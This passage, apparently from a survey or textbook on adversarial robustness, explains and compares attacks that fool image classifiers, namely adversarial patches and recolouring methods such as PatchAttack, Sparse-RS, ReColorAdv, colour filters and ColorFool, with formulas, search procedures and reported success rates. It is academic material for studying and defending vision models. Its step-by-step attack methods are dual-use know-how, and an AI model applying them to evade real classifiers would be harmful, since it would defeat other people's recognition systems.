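Both of these methods need the network's gradients, but PatchAttack, by Yang and colleagues, needs only its output scores. Without gradients, an attacker has to find good patch content by trial and error, which means choosing about 3,000 numbers for a square covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Yang and colleagues reduced the search by preparing a dictionary of textures in advance, with 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

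They built it from the ImageNet training images with VGG19, a network they did not attack:

1. For each image of a class, find the regions that matter most to VGG19's decision and mask out the rest. Yang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that scores image regions by their influence on a label. This keeps the background out of the dictionary.
2. Run the masked image through VGG19 and compute a Gram matrix at each of four layers. Join the four matrices into one long list of numbers.
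3. Sort the lists for each class into 30 clusters with the k-means algorithm, which groups similar lists together, and keep the centre of each cluster.
4. For each centre, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the picture's own Gram matrices match it. The result is a texture image.

A Gram matrix records which visual features occur together, regardless of where. If Fᵢₖ is the response of feature i at position k, the entry for features i and j is

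Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Suppose one feature responds to orange and another to dark stripes, and both have the responses (1, 0, 1, 0) over four positions. Their entry in the matrix is 2, and it would stay 2 if the orange stripes moved elsewhere in the picture. If the stripes appeared only where there was no orange, with responses (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry would be 0. The matrix therefore keeps a tiger's texture but not its outline.

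Yang and colleagues trained an agent to carry out the attack using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The agent is a small neural network that makes five choices in order. Two set the patch's position in the image, one selects a texture from the 30 available for the class, and two set where in the texture image to cut the patch. The patch's size is fixed in advance. The attack then pastes the patch into the image, queries the classifier and computes the reward from the classifier's scores.

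In its general form the reward is

- for a targeted attack, r = ln y′ − A/σ²
- for an untargeted attack, r = ln(1 − y) − A/σ²

where y′ is the classifier's score for the target label, y is its score for the correct label, A is the area that the patches cover, and σ sets how heavily the area counts. The area term applies only to single-coloured patches, whose size the agent chooses for itself. Textured patches have a fixed size, so their reward is just ln y′ or ln(1 − y). The logarithm rewards early progress. If the correct label's score falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the classifier still answers correctly, but ln(1 − y) rises from −4.6 to −2.3.

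The agent learns by minimising −r·ln P, where r is the reward and P is the probability it gave to the choices it made. The rewards are never positive, so on their own they would make every choice less likely after the agent tried it. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, so that choices whose reward exceeds the baseline become more likely.

If one patch is not enough, the program keeps it in place and trains a second agent to add another. It stops when the attack succeeds or the number of patches reaches a limit.

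### Removing evidence and adding it

Yang and colleagues compared textured patches with single-coloured ones placed by a similar agent. They also tested an older method by Fawzi and Frossard, which positions grey rectangles by random sampling. The table gives results on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet images. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries per image, and targeted attacks up to 50,000. The area and query figures are averages, and the target rate is the share of images that received the target label.

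| Untargeted attack | Accuracy left | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | – | – |
| Grey, random sampling | 0.4% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Grey, agent | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Coloured, agent | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Textured, up to eight patches of 2% | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |

| Targeted attack | Target rate | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, random sampling | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
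| Coloured, agent | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Textured, up to ten patches of 2% | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Textured, up to ten patches of 4% | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |

All the untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to almost zero, but textured patches covered less than half the area that grey ones did and needed about a tenth of the queries. Each textured patch covered 2% of the image and the average total was 3.10%, so one or two were usually enough.

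The gap is much wider for targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues conclude that a plain patch can only remove information. A grey rectangle over a bird's head may stop the network from recognising a bird, but it adds no evidence for the label "lionfish", which a texture taken from lionfish would add. The older method's grey rectangles covered over 70% of the picture and still produced the target label less than a quarter of the time. At that size a person might not recognise the object either, and Yang and colleagues do not count the result as a successful attack.

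The comparison is imperfect because the attacks also differed in the number and shape of the patches and in how the agents worked. A plain colour also adds a little evidence, which may be why coloured patches needed less area than grey ones. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a jump from 25.9% to 97.6% while the area fell by more than half. The trained patches of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues fit the same explanation, since both came to resemble their targets.

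The textures came from VGG19 but worked about equally well on other networks. On DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNet-V2, the untargeted attack with 2% patches covered between 2.74% and 3.25% of the picture, and the targeted attack with 4% patches had a target rate of at least 99.7%. Yang and colleagues also fooled a network trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations.

Yang and colleagues found that textured patches can also fool a network trained to rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues had trained the network on a modified ImageNet, in which each photograph keeps its shapes but has the textures of a randomly chosen style, so texture does not help predict the label. The network classified 73.7% of unaltered images correctly. Textured patches covering 3.17% of the picture on average reduced this to 0.2%, after about 1,030 queries. In the targeted attack, patches of 2% had a target rate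 of 96.3% and covered 8.36% of the picture, slightly more than on ResNet-50. Patches of 4% had a target rate of 100%.

So the training gave almost no protection, even though the patches left most of the object's shape visible. One possible reason is that a network that has learned to use shape can still respond to other features. The agent can test hundreds of patterns and needs only one that still changes the scores. The textures may also contain small shapes, such as an eye or the edge of a petal, that a shape-trained network would respond to.

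### Random search without a dictionary

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, showed that a query attacker does not need a dictionary or an agent. Their program starts with a patch of randomly placed coloured squares at a random position in the image. For an untargeted attack, it then tries random changes, as Square Attack does, and keeps those that reduce the correct label's lead, until another label scores higher.

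Each change affects either the patch's position or its content. To move the patch, the program picks a nearby position, within a range that shrinks as the search goes on. To change the content, it recolours a square inside the patch. These squares also shrink, and towards the end the program alters one colour channel at a time. Random search suits patches because positions are measured in whole pixels, and a gradient can't show whether a jump across the picture would help.

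Croce and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images. They compared it with PatchAttack limited to a single patch, and with a white-box attack that used PGD to optimize the patch's content and also searched for its position.

| Success rate | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| *Untargeted, 20 by 20 pixels, up to 10,000 queries* | | |
| Random search | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| PatchAttack, one patch | 46.1% | 49.0% |
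| White-box attack | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| *Targeted, 40 by 40 pixels, up to 50,000 queries* | | |
| Random search | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| PatchAttack, one patch | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| White-box attack | 99.4% | 94.8% |

In the untargeted attack on ResNet, random search came within three percentage points of the white-box attack's success rate, using a patch that covered 0.8% of the image. The median was about 440 queries, but the mean was about 2,800 because the attack used its whole query budget on images it failed to fool. Gradients helped much more in targeted attacks, where random search was nearly 40 points behind on ResNet.

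PatchAttack's low scores are consistent with the near-perfect ones that Yang and colleagues reported. Their targeted attack could add up to ten patches and covered 8 to 10% of the picture on average, while Croce and colleagues allowed PatchAttack a single patch covering 3.2%. In such a small area, setting each pixel freely helps more than cutting a piece from a ready-made texture.

A patch is easier to put into a physical scene than scattered pixel changes are, but it is a much weaker attack for the number of pixels it alters. In the same paper, Croce and colleagues let random search scatter its changes over the image, and 50 pixels were enough to fool VGG and ResNet on nearly every image within the same 10,000 queries. A 20 by 20 patch alters 400 pixels and still failed on 12% of images for VGG and 20% for ResNet.

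Croce and colleagues also used random search to make universal targeted patches of 50 by 50 pixels, with 100,000 queries per patch. They tested each change on a batch of 30 training images and drew a new batch every 10,000 queries to keep the patch from overfitting to a few images. When pasted at random positions on new images, these patches had a success rate of 70.8% on VGG. A variant that took its content updates from Square Attack reached 72.9%. When they instead trained patches on ResNet with PGD and transferred them to VGG, the rate was 3.3%.

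### Transferred patches and image noise

Many of the most recent tests reuse patches made for other networks, so the weakness of that transferred patch matters for them. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten ready-made patches so that researchers can test a classifier without training new ones. Each is a square of 50 by 50 pixels aimed at one label, such as "banana", "sock" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' method to train the patches on three convolutional networks together, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. They call this test approximate and say that attacking the classifier directly would measure its robustness more accurately.

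In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied the ten patches to 5,000 images and ran ten ImageNet classifiers on the patched images. They then repeated the test with one of three kinds of random noise added to the images. The table shows the results for impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and noise | Target rate, patch | Target rate, patch and noise |
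|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet* | 64.6% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 26.3% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-18* | 76.1% | 29.8% | 1.6% | 46.1% | 77.2% |
| SqueezeNet* | 66.6% | 10.5% | 0.3% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 2.7% | 11.7% | 38.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.5% | 47.4% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 30.7% |
| Xception | 74.9% | 38.9% | 9.3% | 8.3% | 15.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.1% | 51.6% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 12.5% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
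| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 62.8% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

*Pintor and colleagues trained the patches on these three networks.

The patches were most effective against the networks they were made for. On the other five convolutional networks, they still lowered accuracy by 22 to 36 points but rarely produced the target label. Ordinary convolutional classifiers are therefore still vulnerable, even to patches designed for older networks.

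The accuracy figures for patches with noise are harder to interpret because Kumar and Agarwal did not report accuracy under noise alone, so we cannot tell how much of ResNet-50's fall from 60.9% to 12.5% is due to the patch. The target rates are better evidence that the patch and the noise interact. There is no particular reason for random noise to make a network predict "banana", yet adding it raised ResNet-50's target rate from 7.0% to 30.3%. The other two kinds of noise had similar effects. A plausible explanation is that the noise weakens the evidence for the real object, while the patch remains effective because its pattern is bold and concentrated.

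### Vision transformers

The last two classifiers in the table, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, are vision transformers. A convolutional network builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token using all the others, an operation called attention. Swin-Tiny limits attention to windows within the picture. The patches lowered each transformer's accuracy by no more than about two and a half points, and Kumar and Agarwal suggest that global attention makes transformers more robust.

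Their experiment cannot establish whether transformers resist patches, because all ten patches were made for convolutional networks. It shows that these patches transfer poorly to transformers. Testing whether transformers resist patches requires making the patches for a transformer.

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, replaced image regions with adversarial patches to test a defence. They attacked two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, with full access to each network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy without the defence.

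| Patch | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 83.8% |
| Brown and colleagues' method, 40 by 40 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Brown and colleagues' method, 50 by 50 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| LaVAN, 40 by 40 | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| LaVAN, 50 by 50 | 0.3% | 4.1% |

ViT-B/16 thus had an accuracy of 82.7% under transferred patches of 50 by 50 pixels, but 1.2% or less under patches of the same size made for it. The two studies used different test images. The exact figures from Chattopadhyay and colleagues also need some caution, because one of their tables contains an accuracy of 100.3%, and the undefended results for one attack reappear in another table under a different attack's name. But such errors are unlikely to explain an 80-point difference.

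Attention may even help the attacker. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels touches between 9 and 16 of the 196 squares into which ViT-B/16 divides an image, but attention lets the tokens for all the other squares draw on the tokens for those few. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the attack as a hijacking of attention, in which the patch's tokens gain so much weight that they dominate the token used to classify the image.

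Researchers have less evidence on whether several small patches are worse for a transformer than one large one. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested LaVAN patches in the corners of ImageNet pictures, but only on classifiers with a defence. A transformer that classifies from partial views of the picture had a robust accuracy of 35.3% with one patch covering 4% of the picture and 31.2% with four patches covering 1% each. With an added filter designed to smooth out small disturbances, accuracy was instead higher with four patches (46.3%) than with one (36.7%). Accuracy on unaltered images also varied between the settings, so the patches do not account for all of these differences.

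## Recolouring a whole image with one colour rule

An attacker who recolours an image can change every pixel but has to apply the same rule to all of them, whereas a patch attacker has complete control over a small part of the image. How much damage a recolouring attacker can do depends on which rules the threat model permits, and researchers often state the limits in a colour space other than RGB.

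### RGB, HSV, CIELUV and Lab

A colour space is a way of writing colours as numbers, usually three. RGB suits screens and classifiers, but equal distances in RGB do not look equal. The standard lightness scale runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Adding 0.1 to the green value of a medium grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), raises its lightness by about 7 points, while adding 0.1 to the blue value raises it by less than 1. Both changes are the same distance in RGB, but the eye responds much more strongly to green light than to blue.

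HSV describes the same colours by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which runs from red at 0 through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red at 1. Saturation is 0 for greys and 1 for the most vivid colours. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. A tan pixel, (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), has a hue of 0.08, a saturation of 0.5 and a value of 0.8.

Value is a poor measure of how bright a colour looks. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow has a lightness of 97 and blue has a lightness of 32. Verou uses the same pair to criticise HSL, a colour model similar to HSV, in *2 posts on CSS Color 4*.

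The International Commission on Illumination adopted CIELUV and CIELAB (Lab) in 1976. Each has one axis for lightness, L, and two for chroma, which covers hue and colourfulness together. In Lab, the chroma axes run from green to red and from blue to yellow. The designers wanted the straight-line distance between two colours to match how different they look. Neither fully achieves this, and Lab is especially uneven among blues, but both come closer than RGB.

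### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced what Fazlija and colleagues call the first colour-based unrestricted attack. They started from a psychological finding that people name new objects by shape more than by colour or size. If so, people should give an object the same label when its colours change, and a good classifier should too.

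The attack adds one number, δH, to the hue of every pixel and another, δS, to the saturation:

h′ = (h + δH) mod 1, s′ = clip(s + δS, 0, 1), v′ = v

Hue wraps around because the colour wheel is a circle. The value v stays the same. With δH = 0.5 and δS = 0, the tan pixel (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) becomes a greyish blue, (0.4, 0.6, 0.8). Its red and blue numbers each change by 0.4, nearly thirteen times the usual limit of 8/255. Greys have no saturation, so shifting only the hue leaves them unchanged.

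The program searches for a shift that works by guessing at random, up to 1,000 times per image. In trial i, counting from 0, it draws δH from the whole colour wheel and δS from the range −i/1000 to i/1000. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and the program tries large changes of saturation, which make a picture garish or grey, only after milder ones have failed. It stops as soon as the predicted label is wrong. This is a query attack because it needs only the classifier's predicted label.

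On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random hue was enough to fool the network. When Hosseini and Poovendran aimed for specific wrong labels, they succeeded in 35.4% of cases, so they could give an average image about three of the nine wrong labels. A network trained against norm-bounded attacks did little better than the ordinary one, with 8.4% accuracy. Training VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images helped much more. The resulting network kept 69.1% accuracy under attack, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 89.9%.

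Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own judgement that the recoloured objects remained recognisable. CIFAR-10 suits the attack because colour does not define any of its ten classes. Recognisable objects can still look wrong, and Laidlaw and Feizi criticise the attack for producing green skies and purple grass. Fazlija and colleagues later showed the attack's images to human raters.

Some colour changes cause errors without any search. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) reports a test of 27 fixed tints on 50,000 ImageNet images. Magenta lowered ResNet-50's accuracy the most, from 85.8% to 49.3%. Recolouring attacks therefore succeed partly because classifiers are ordinarily sensitive to colour, and choosing the colours separately for each image makes the attacks more successful.

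### ReColorAdv: a map from colours to colours

Laidlaw and Feizi wanted a colour rule that was more flexible than two shifts but harder to notice. Their attack, ReColorAdv, can shift each colour in its own direction.

An 8-bit image can contain over 16 million colours, too many to list one by one, so ReColorAdv defines the rule f only on a grid. In RGB, the grid has 25 levels each of red, green and blue, or 15,625 colours. For a colour between grid points, the program uses trilinear interpolation, which averages the new colours of the eight corners of the surrounding cube, giving nearer corners more weight. Along a single axis, if f sends 0.40 to 0.46 and 0.50 to 0.52, then 0.43, which is 30% of the way from 0.40 to 0.50, goes to 0.7 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.478.

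Each grid colour needs three numbers, so the attacker chooses 46,875 numbers in all, about fifteen times as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. Because the grid is so fine and the image has only 1,024 pixels, a rule without further restrictions could change many pixels almost individually, much as ordinary noise does.

ReColorAdv restricts the rule in two ways. It limits how far each grid colour g may move along each axis i:

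|f(g)ᵢ − gᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

In RGB, the limit is 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which is roughly three times the usual limit of 8/255. It also holds for colours between grid points, because their shifts are weighted averages of the shifts at the surrounding grid points.

The attack also adds up how differently neighbouring grid colours move:

L_smooth(f) = Σ over g, Σ over neighbours g′ of g, ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(g′) − g′)‖₂

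If two neighbouring greens both gain 0.06 of red, the pair adds nothing to this penalty. If one gains 0.06 and the other loses 0.06, their changes differ by 0.12. The limit of 0.1 alone would allow this, because each change is only 0.06.

The program looks for the rule that minimises

L_adv(f, x) + λ · L_smooth(f), with λ = 0.05

where L_adv is the correct label's lead over its strongest rival in the network's raw scores, and is zero once the rival has overtaken it. The search is a form of PGD that adjusts the colour rule instead of the pixels:

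1. Recolour the image with the current rule and run it through the network.
2. Compute the loss and the smoothness penalty.
3. Follow the gradient back through the interpolation to the grid, and adjust the grid's new colours to reduce the total.
4. Clip any grid colour that has moved beyond the limit.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds and keep the result with the lowest loss.

When the label has changed and L_adv is zero, only the penalty remains to reduce, so later rounds tend to make the rule smoother.

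Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in CIELUV, with each axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.06. This limit is 6 points out of 100 for lightness. For chroma, they state it as 3 units, but it works out to 12 under their rescaling formula. They used 32 grid levels for each chroma axis but only 16 for lightness, because a finer lightness grid sometimes gave light and dark parts of the same object unrelated colours. For instance, the light parts of a white car might turn green and the dark parts purple.

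### Results on an undefended network

The target was a ResNet-32 that classified 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. ReColorAdv reduced its accuracy to 5.9% in RGB and 3.0% in CIELUV. In one of Laidlaw and Feizi's examples, the RGB version left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked more natural.

They compared further variants in a shorter run of 100 rounds, starting from 92.3%:

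| Colour rule | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, a separate rule for each channel | 9.3% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, a separate rule for each channel | 8.4% |
| YPbPr, a space for video signals | 2.6% |
| HSV, in an approximate form | 2.1% |

Laidlaw and Feizi preferred CIELUV, although it did not give the strongest attack, because distances in HSV and YPbPr match human vision less well. The ranking of colour spaces by attack strength is only rough, since a limit of a given size allows different changes in different spaces.

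A separate-channel rule computes the new red value from the old red value alone, and likewise for green and blue. In RGB, this restriction weakens the attack by about one percentage point, so three simple curves are nearly as effective as a full three-dimensional map.

### Why greyscale conversion does not help

Laidlaw and Feizi found that converting images to greyscale before classifying them did little to protect against ReColorAdv, even though the attack works through colour. The greyscale network they trained was 88.3% accurate on unaltered images, almost four points below the colour network, and ReColorAdv reduced its accuracy to 4.1% in CIELUV and 5.3% in RGB. When they trained a network on ReColorAdv images, adding the greyscale conversion lowered its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 38.9%.

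Converting images to greyscale fails as a defence because the attack changes brightness as well as hue. A typical converter computes each grey as 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B, so an attacker who adds 0.1 to all three numbers raises the grey by 0.1, about three times 8/255. Because the recolouring happens before the conversion, the attacker can also give different greys to a red and a green that would otherwise have become the same grey. The hue shift that turned the tan pixel blue left its HSV value unchanged but lowered its grey from 0.64 to 0.56. Only an attack that kept the weighted sum fixed would disappear in greyscale.

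Greyscale does offer some protection when the attacker has not planned for it. In *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), Zhao, Liu and Larson took images made to fool Inception-v3, converted them to greyscale and gave them to ResNet-50. The conversion reduced the success of four recolouring attacks more than image compression, smoothing or resizing did. It weakened ReColorAdv least, which the team thinks is probably because ReColorAdv relies more on brightness. In the earlier test, ReColorAdv attacked the network with the greyscale step included, which is a fairer test of a defence that attackers know about.

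### Combining a colour rule with pixel noise

An attacker who scales a greyscale image's brightness by up to a fraction ε₂, and then changes each pixel by up to a smaller amount ε₁, can produce images that neither change could produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi's proof starts with a pixel x₂ brighter than ε₁/ε₂ and any other pixel x₁.

The combined attacker loses nothing, since either change can be zero. To show that the attacker gains something, it is enough to find one new image:

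1. Darken the whole picture by the factor 1 − ε₂, then raise only x₁ by ε₁. The two pixels become (1 − ε₂)x₁ + ε₁ and (1 − ε₂)x₂. Both changes are within their limits, and every value stays between 0 and 1.
2. Noise alone cannot produce this image. The pixel x₂ has fallen by ε₂x₂, which is more than ε₁ because x₂ is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.
3. Scaling alone cannot produce it either. To bring x₂ to its new value, the factor must be exactly 1 − ε₂, and this leaves x₁ too dark by ε₁.

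These steps give (0.37, 0.64) for the earlier example, where the pixels are (0.4, 0.8), ε₂ = 0.2 and ε₁ = 0.05. The second pixel moves by 0.16, more than three times the noise limit. Scaling could not produce this result either, because the first pixel keeps 92.5% of its brightness and the second only 80%.

The theorem proves that the extra images exist, but not that any of them fools a classifier. The undefended ResNet-32 can't be used to test this, because noise of 8/255 alone already reduces its accuracy to zero. Adversarially trained networks keep some accuracy under noise, and on these Laidlaw and Feizi found that combined attacks were usually stronger.

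### Colour filters

ReColorAdv's grid of thousands of colours is hard for a person to interpret. *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) instead uses colour curves, which are familiar from photo-editing software. Each of the three RGB channels has its own curve, which maps each old value to a new one.

The filter divides the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces. The number θₖ is the amount by which the curve rises over piece k, and a value x in that piece becomes

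F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θₖ

The θs are never negative and add up to 1. If they all equal 1/K, the image stays the same. With four pieces and θ = (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), the value 0.3 becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18, and 0.6 becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62. The curve never falls, so if one pixel is brighter than another in a channel, it cannot become the darker of the two. Zhao and colleagues used 64 pieces per channel, or 192 θs in total.

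The attack uses gradients to minimise the correct label's lead plus a penalty, λ Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)², that keeps the curve near the straight line. Without the penalty, colours became unrealistic. Random search, which worked for two shifts, did much worse here and got even worse with more pieces, whereas the gradient-based attack improved.

Zhao and colleagues compared the filter with ReColorAdv on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. Both attacks had full access to Inception-v3, and the team then tested the altered images on other networks. The last column gives the largest change to any RGB value.

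| Attack | Success on Inception-v3 | Transfer to AlexNet | Transfer to ResNet-50 | Largest change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, limit 16/255 | 79.3% | 9.8% | 4.5% | 64 |
| ReColorAdv, limit 51/255 | 89.2% | 31.2% | 15.6% | 97 |
| Colour filter | 93.2% | 41.1% | 16.4% | 46 |

The filter fooled more networks with smaller peak changes, but the ranking depends on the settings. In their later paper, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the attacks until they transferred about equally well. ReColorAdv then succeeded slightly more often on Inception-v3, at 90.0% against 88.7% for a revised filter. Viewers preferred ReColorAdv's images to the revised filter's 67.1% of the time.

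The later paper also separates the effect of filtering from the effect of searching for a harmful filter. Two ordinary Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster, lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8% respectively. Zhao and colleagues then optimised a filter for each image to fool the classifier while staying close to the look of Nashville or Toaster, and accuracy fell to 8.7% and 8.5%.

A related attack in *ALA* (2022) applies a 64-piece curve to lightness alone. Converting its images to greyscale would not remove the change.

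### A limit, but a different one

These attacks can all leave the standard norm ball, but each is restricted in some way. The hue and saturation attack does not limit how far a colour moves. For example, half a turn of the colour wheel sends pure red, (1, 0, 0), to cyan, (0, 1, 1), which changes every RGB value as much as possible. But the attack has only two parameters, which determine the change to the whole image. ReColorAdv has many more parameters but limits how far each colour moves.

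Zhao and colleagues' revised filter replaces the penalty with a strict limit on the curve's shape. Each θ must lie between 1/K and ε/K before the program rescales the θ values to add up to 1, so the steepest part of the curve can be at most ε times as steep as the flattest. At ε = 1 the picture cannot change. The comparison with ReColorAdv used ε = 16.

This ε is not a distance between images, but it implies one. The largest shift that such a curve can give any value is

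(√ε − 1) / (√ε + 1)

For ε = 16, the filter can change a colour value by up to 0.6. For example, a curve that rises gently up to 0.8 and steeply afterwards turns 0.8 into 0.2. A change of 0.6 is nineteen times 8/255, and an L-infinity ball of that radius would include a uniform grey picture. The filter cannot turn an ordinary photograph into uniform grey, because it keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 and cannot make any part of the curve completely flat.

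The attack's strength depends heavily on the size of the limit. In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) ran the RGB version of ReColorAdv on the same undefended ResNet-32, but let each colour value move by only 8/255. After 100 rounds, the network still classified 63.8% of images correctly, compared with 8.2% in the 100-round test at a limit of 0.1. Dia and colleagues had also relaxed the smoothness requirement, which should have made the attack stronger. Ordinary noise under the same 8/255 limit reduced accuracy to zero.

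Within the usual norm ball, then, the restriction to one colour rule seriously weakens an attack, and most of ReColorAdv's strength comes from its larger limit. Laidlaw and Feizi justify that limit by arguing that a uniform change of 0.1 leaves a picture almost indistinguishable from the original. They support this with example images and a learned measure of visual similarity, not with a study of human viewers.

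## Recolouring region by region within plausible colours

A wall can be beige, blue or green without looking odd, but a green face or a purple lawn looks wrong at once. An attacker can therefore limit the colour change in each region according to what it shows, making large changes where people expect variety and small ones, or none, elsewhere.

An attack that applies one colour rule to the whole image, such as ReColorAdv, must change a white shirt and the white wall behind it in the same way. An attack that works region by region can turn the wall deep blue and leave the shirt white.

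### ColorFool

*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2020) is a query attack that recolours an image region by region and needs only the classifier's predicted label. It treats people, vegetation, water and sky as sensitive regions and limits them to plausible colours. Everything else may take any colour.

1. Run a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 150 kinds of thing, such as wall, tree or sea. The network learned these from ADE20K, a collection of labelled photographs of scenes.
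2. Mark the pixels that belong to the four sensitive kinds.
3. Convert the image to Lab. Lightness stays fixed throughout, and only the two chroma values change: a, from green (negative) to red (positive), and b, from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).
4. Draw a random shift in a and b for each sensitive region from its natural range. For the rest of the image, draw one from the full range, −127 to 128 on each axis.
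5. Multiply the shifts by n/N, where n is the number of the current trial and N the maximum number of trials, and add them to every pixel in the region.
6. Convert back to RGB and query the classifier. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise return to step 4.

The natural ranges come from research on colourising greyscale photographs, in which people suggested colours for objects. For people the range is zero, so their colours never change. For vegetation the range depends on the colours already present. If a runs from l to u within the region, the shift in a must lie between −128 − l and −u. For example, if a hedge has a between −30 and −10 and b between 15 and 40, a may shift by −98 to 10 and b by −15 to 87, so the hedge always ends up somewhere between green and yellow.

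Sky and water must end up between green and blue. These ranges are wide, each covering a quarter of the chroma plane, so a sky may turn turquoise. But they exclude some natural colours. An orange sunset has positive a and b, so every permitted shift moves it towards green and blue.

A photograph might show a person in front of a beige wall, with the wall at (70, 0, 10) in Lab, or about (0.70, 0.67, 0.60) in RGB. If N is 1,000 and the random draw for the wall is −40 in a and −60 in b, then on trial 50 the program adds only a twentieth of this, −2 and −3, and the wall hardly changes. On trial 500 the same draw would move the wall to (70, −20, −20), a light blue of about (0.37, 0.72, 0.81) in RGB. The wall's red value would then have dropped by 0.33, some 21 times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, while the person's pixels would be unchanged. In one of Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues' examples,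 the attack changed the classifier's label for a picture of a person from "suit" to "racket" without changing the person's colours.

The table gives the share of images whose predicted label changed. Private-Places365 is a set of 3,000 photographs of private scenes.

| Made on | Tested on | Private-Places365 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 97.5% | 91.7% |
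| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 33.4% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-50 | AlexNet | 49.1% | 64.1% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 97.1% | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 26.7% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-18 | AlexNet | 47.5% | 69.6% | 54.3% |
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 99.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 17.1% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| AlexNet | ResNet-18 | 15.7% | 5.5% | 14.7% |

ColorFool nearly always succeeds on the network it can query, but its transfer rate depends on the pair of networks. AlexNet, the least accurate of the three, is easy to fool with images made for a ResNet. Images made for AlexNet seldom fool a ResNet, probably because a small colour change was enough to fool AlexNet, so the search stopped there.

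Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a version without the natural ranges, so that every region could take any colour. On ImageNet, it changed ResNet-50's label for 94.8% of images, against 91.7% with the ranges, and transferred to ResNet-18 in 36.2% of cases, against 34.8%. Keeping the colours of people, plants, water and sky natural therefore makes the attack only slightly less successful. Either the ranges are wide enough to include a colour that fools the classifier, or recolouring the rest of the picture is usually enough.

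The older hue and saturation attack of Hosseini and Poovendran transferred better. The ImageNet images it generated using ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 in 54.0% of cases and AlexNet in 76.9%. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to the attack's large changes across the whole picture, including the regions most informative for the classifier.

### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

ColorFool's list of sensitive regions is short. It omits dogs, bananas, fire engines and roads, so the attack may turn a banana blue. The cAdv attack, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019), has no such list. It uses a colourisation network, which adds colour to greyscale photographs and has learned from its training data which colours objects usually have.

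The network takes three inputs: the lightness of the image, a few colour hints, and a mask that records where the hints are. A user who marks one point on a car as red gets a car that is red up to its edges. The attacker chooses the hints so that the finished picture fools a classifier. In symbols, the attacker looks for the hints H and mask M that minimise

J( F( C(X_L, H, M) ), t )

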